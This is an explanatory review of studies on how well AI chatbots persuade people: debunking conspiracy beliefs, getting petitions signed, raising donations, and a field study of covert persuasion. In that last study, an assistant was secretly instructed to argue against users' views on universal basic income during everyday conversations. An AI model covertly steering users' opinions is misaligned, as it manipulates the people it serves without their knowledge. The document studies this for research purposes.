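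The AI raised accuracy on the items it discussed by about 21 percentage points on average, and people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But participants didn't become better judges. Before any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the final session than at the start of the first (15.3 lower to 1.7 higher). On the new items they judged after talking with the AI, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the final session than in the first. Nearly all of that decline came from fake items, which people increasingly accepted as real.

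Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of dependence on the AI, although they also mention fatigue. The study can't separate the two because every participant used the AI. People who judged headlines for a month without it might also have grown bored and careless. The final sample was also small, at 67 of the 105 people who had signed up. The study gives good reason to doubt that a few such conversations teach people to spot fakes, but much weaker reason to think they make people worse at it.

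In the 2024 debunking study, talking about one theory also lowered participants' average belief in the other standard conspiracy theories by 3.1 points, and most of that drop remained after two months. Participants may have learned to ask better questions of such theories, such as how many people would have had to keep the secret. They may also have become warier of anything that sounds like a conspiracy, which would lead them to reject true ones as well. The study's measure can't distinguish better judgement from blanket doubt because every item on it was false. Rani and colleagues used a mixture of real and fake items, which makes that distinction possible, and found no improvement.

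### From agreeing to acting

Researchers also want to know whether people act differently after changing their minds. In the second 2024 experiment, participants who had discussed their theory said they would be more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory didn't clearly change, though few had intended to join one anyway. These survey answers don't show whether participants did what they said they would.

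In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured real actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person finished all of these steps.

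Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their study bonus and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to let it keep a donation they could have redirected to another charity.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

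With so few conditions, these correlations are very uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate link could easily exist. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Each had only about 1,000 participants, so its signing rate could be off by a point or two by chance, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

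Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes in both experiments. In the first, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points). In the second, it came last of the eight strategies for signing.

| Strategy in the second experiment | What the AI did | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
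|---|---|---|
| All strategies combined | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Moved from shared values to a specific pledge | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Even the least effective strategy produced more than two thirds of the best one's effect, so facts didn't stop people from signing. All eight versions asked people to sign, and that request may have caused much of the effect. The experiments didn't include a conversation in which the AI only mentioned the petition and asked people to sign it, which would have shown how much any strategy added.

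Self-reported learning showed the same split. In both experiments, conditions in which participants said they learned more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they didn't produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). These correlations are again based on a handful of conditions, though it is reassuring that the second experiment repeated the pattern.

One likely reason is that attitudes and actions changed in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among those who already did. Someone who has always thought that pigs deserve better treatment would learn little from ten more facts about farming, but she may never have signed a petition. Political scientists use "persuasion" for winning over the first group and "mobilisation" for getting the second to act. Facts may be good at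 persuading people but do little to mobilise those who already agree.

This limits how far the ablation results extend. Removing facts sharply reduced changes in conspiracy belief and candidate preference, but a researcher who had counted signatures instead might have concluded that practical planning mattered more than evidence. It may also explain why removing facts made no reliable difference to Polish voting intentions. For conspiracy theories, nobody has shown which parts of the dialogue affect what believers do afterward.

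### When every explanation scores higher

The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured action through donations. Participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

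To find out why, the researchers asked participants to rate their partner on seven mechanisms that might lead people to give. These included stirring their emotions, helping them plan, making them expect to regret not giving, and explaining what a donation would achieve. Each mechanism had two questions, and the AI scored higher than the fundraisers on all 14.

A result like this can't identify a cause because it supports every candidate equally. Participants rated the AI after it had, on average, led them to give more, and the researchers acknowledge that a general sense of having been convinced may have raised all the scores.

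The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, and it was rated 10.3 points out of 100 higher than the fundraisers on that. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was on helping people plan, which wasn't part of its assigned strategy. The AI may have helped people plan anyway, or people who gave may have felt afterwards that they'd had a plan. The ratings can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither would show that planning caused the gifts.

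The petition experiments handled this better because they assigned the strategies at random and compared signing rates to estimate their effects. Participants' ratings were used to check whether each instruction had worked, and people mostly noticed the intended mechanism. A similar donation experiment could give the AI one strategy at a time and measure how much people donate.

When the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice about four and a half months later, they also detected no effect on giving from either the AI's conversations or the fundraisers'. This matters less to a charity, which already has the first donation, than to someone trying to correct a false belief.

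### Paid conversations and ordinary life

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk and usually chose the subject. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the features of a commercial one, let participants get used to it over four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for the next eight weeks.

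One version of the assistant argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject in a survey. The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of quiet persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 21 percentage points after the single conversation and 1 point after the eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

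Part of the reason is that the persuasion seldom reached anyone. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to that version never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. Assignment to the persuasive version raised the share of people who heard its argument at least once by 51 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate for those it reached:

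effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The assistant's remarks about basic income were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and they came up while people were discussing something else. Many people had heard them weeks before the final survey. The estimated effect was about twice as large, at 0.14 standard deviations, among people whose conversations in the last 24 hours had included an opening for the subject, although people weren't randomly assigned to this group.

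Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of covert persuasion. Attempting more of it risks driving users away, since even this restrained version led them to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so a chatbot may have even fewer chances to persuade real users.

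Paid studies could also understate how persuasive AI can be. Their participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, while regular users may come to trust a chatbot that remembers them and that they talk to every day. Velez and colleagues studied a single issue. They changed only the model's instructions, which they kept mild to avoid suspicion, and did not train it to be more persuasive. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote, or whether the moon landings happened, has started the kind of focused conversation in which AI persuades well.

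This last case matters most for debunking, and the evidence on it is mixed. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement from friends and family, so people can be persuaded even when those close to them share the belief. But the participants had signed up for a paid survey without knowing it would be about conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to have such a conversation. Those who did might already have doubts, and could respond to the same facts more readily than the people in the experiments.
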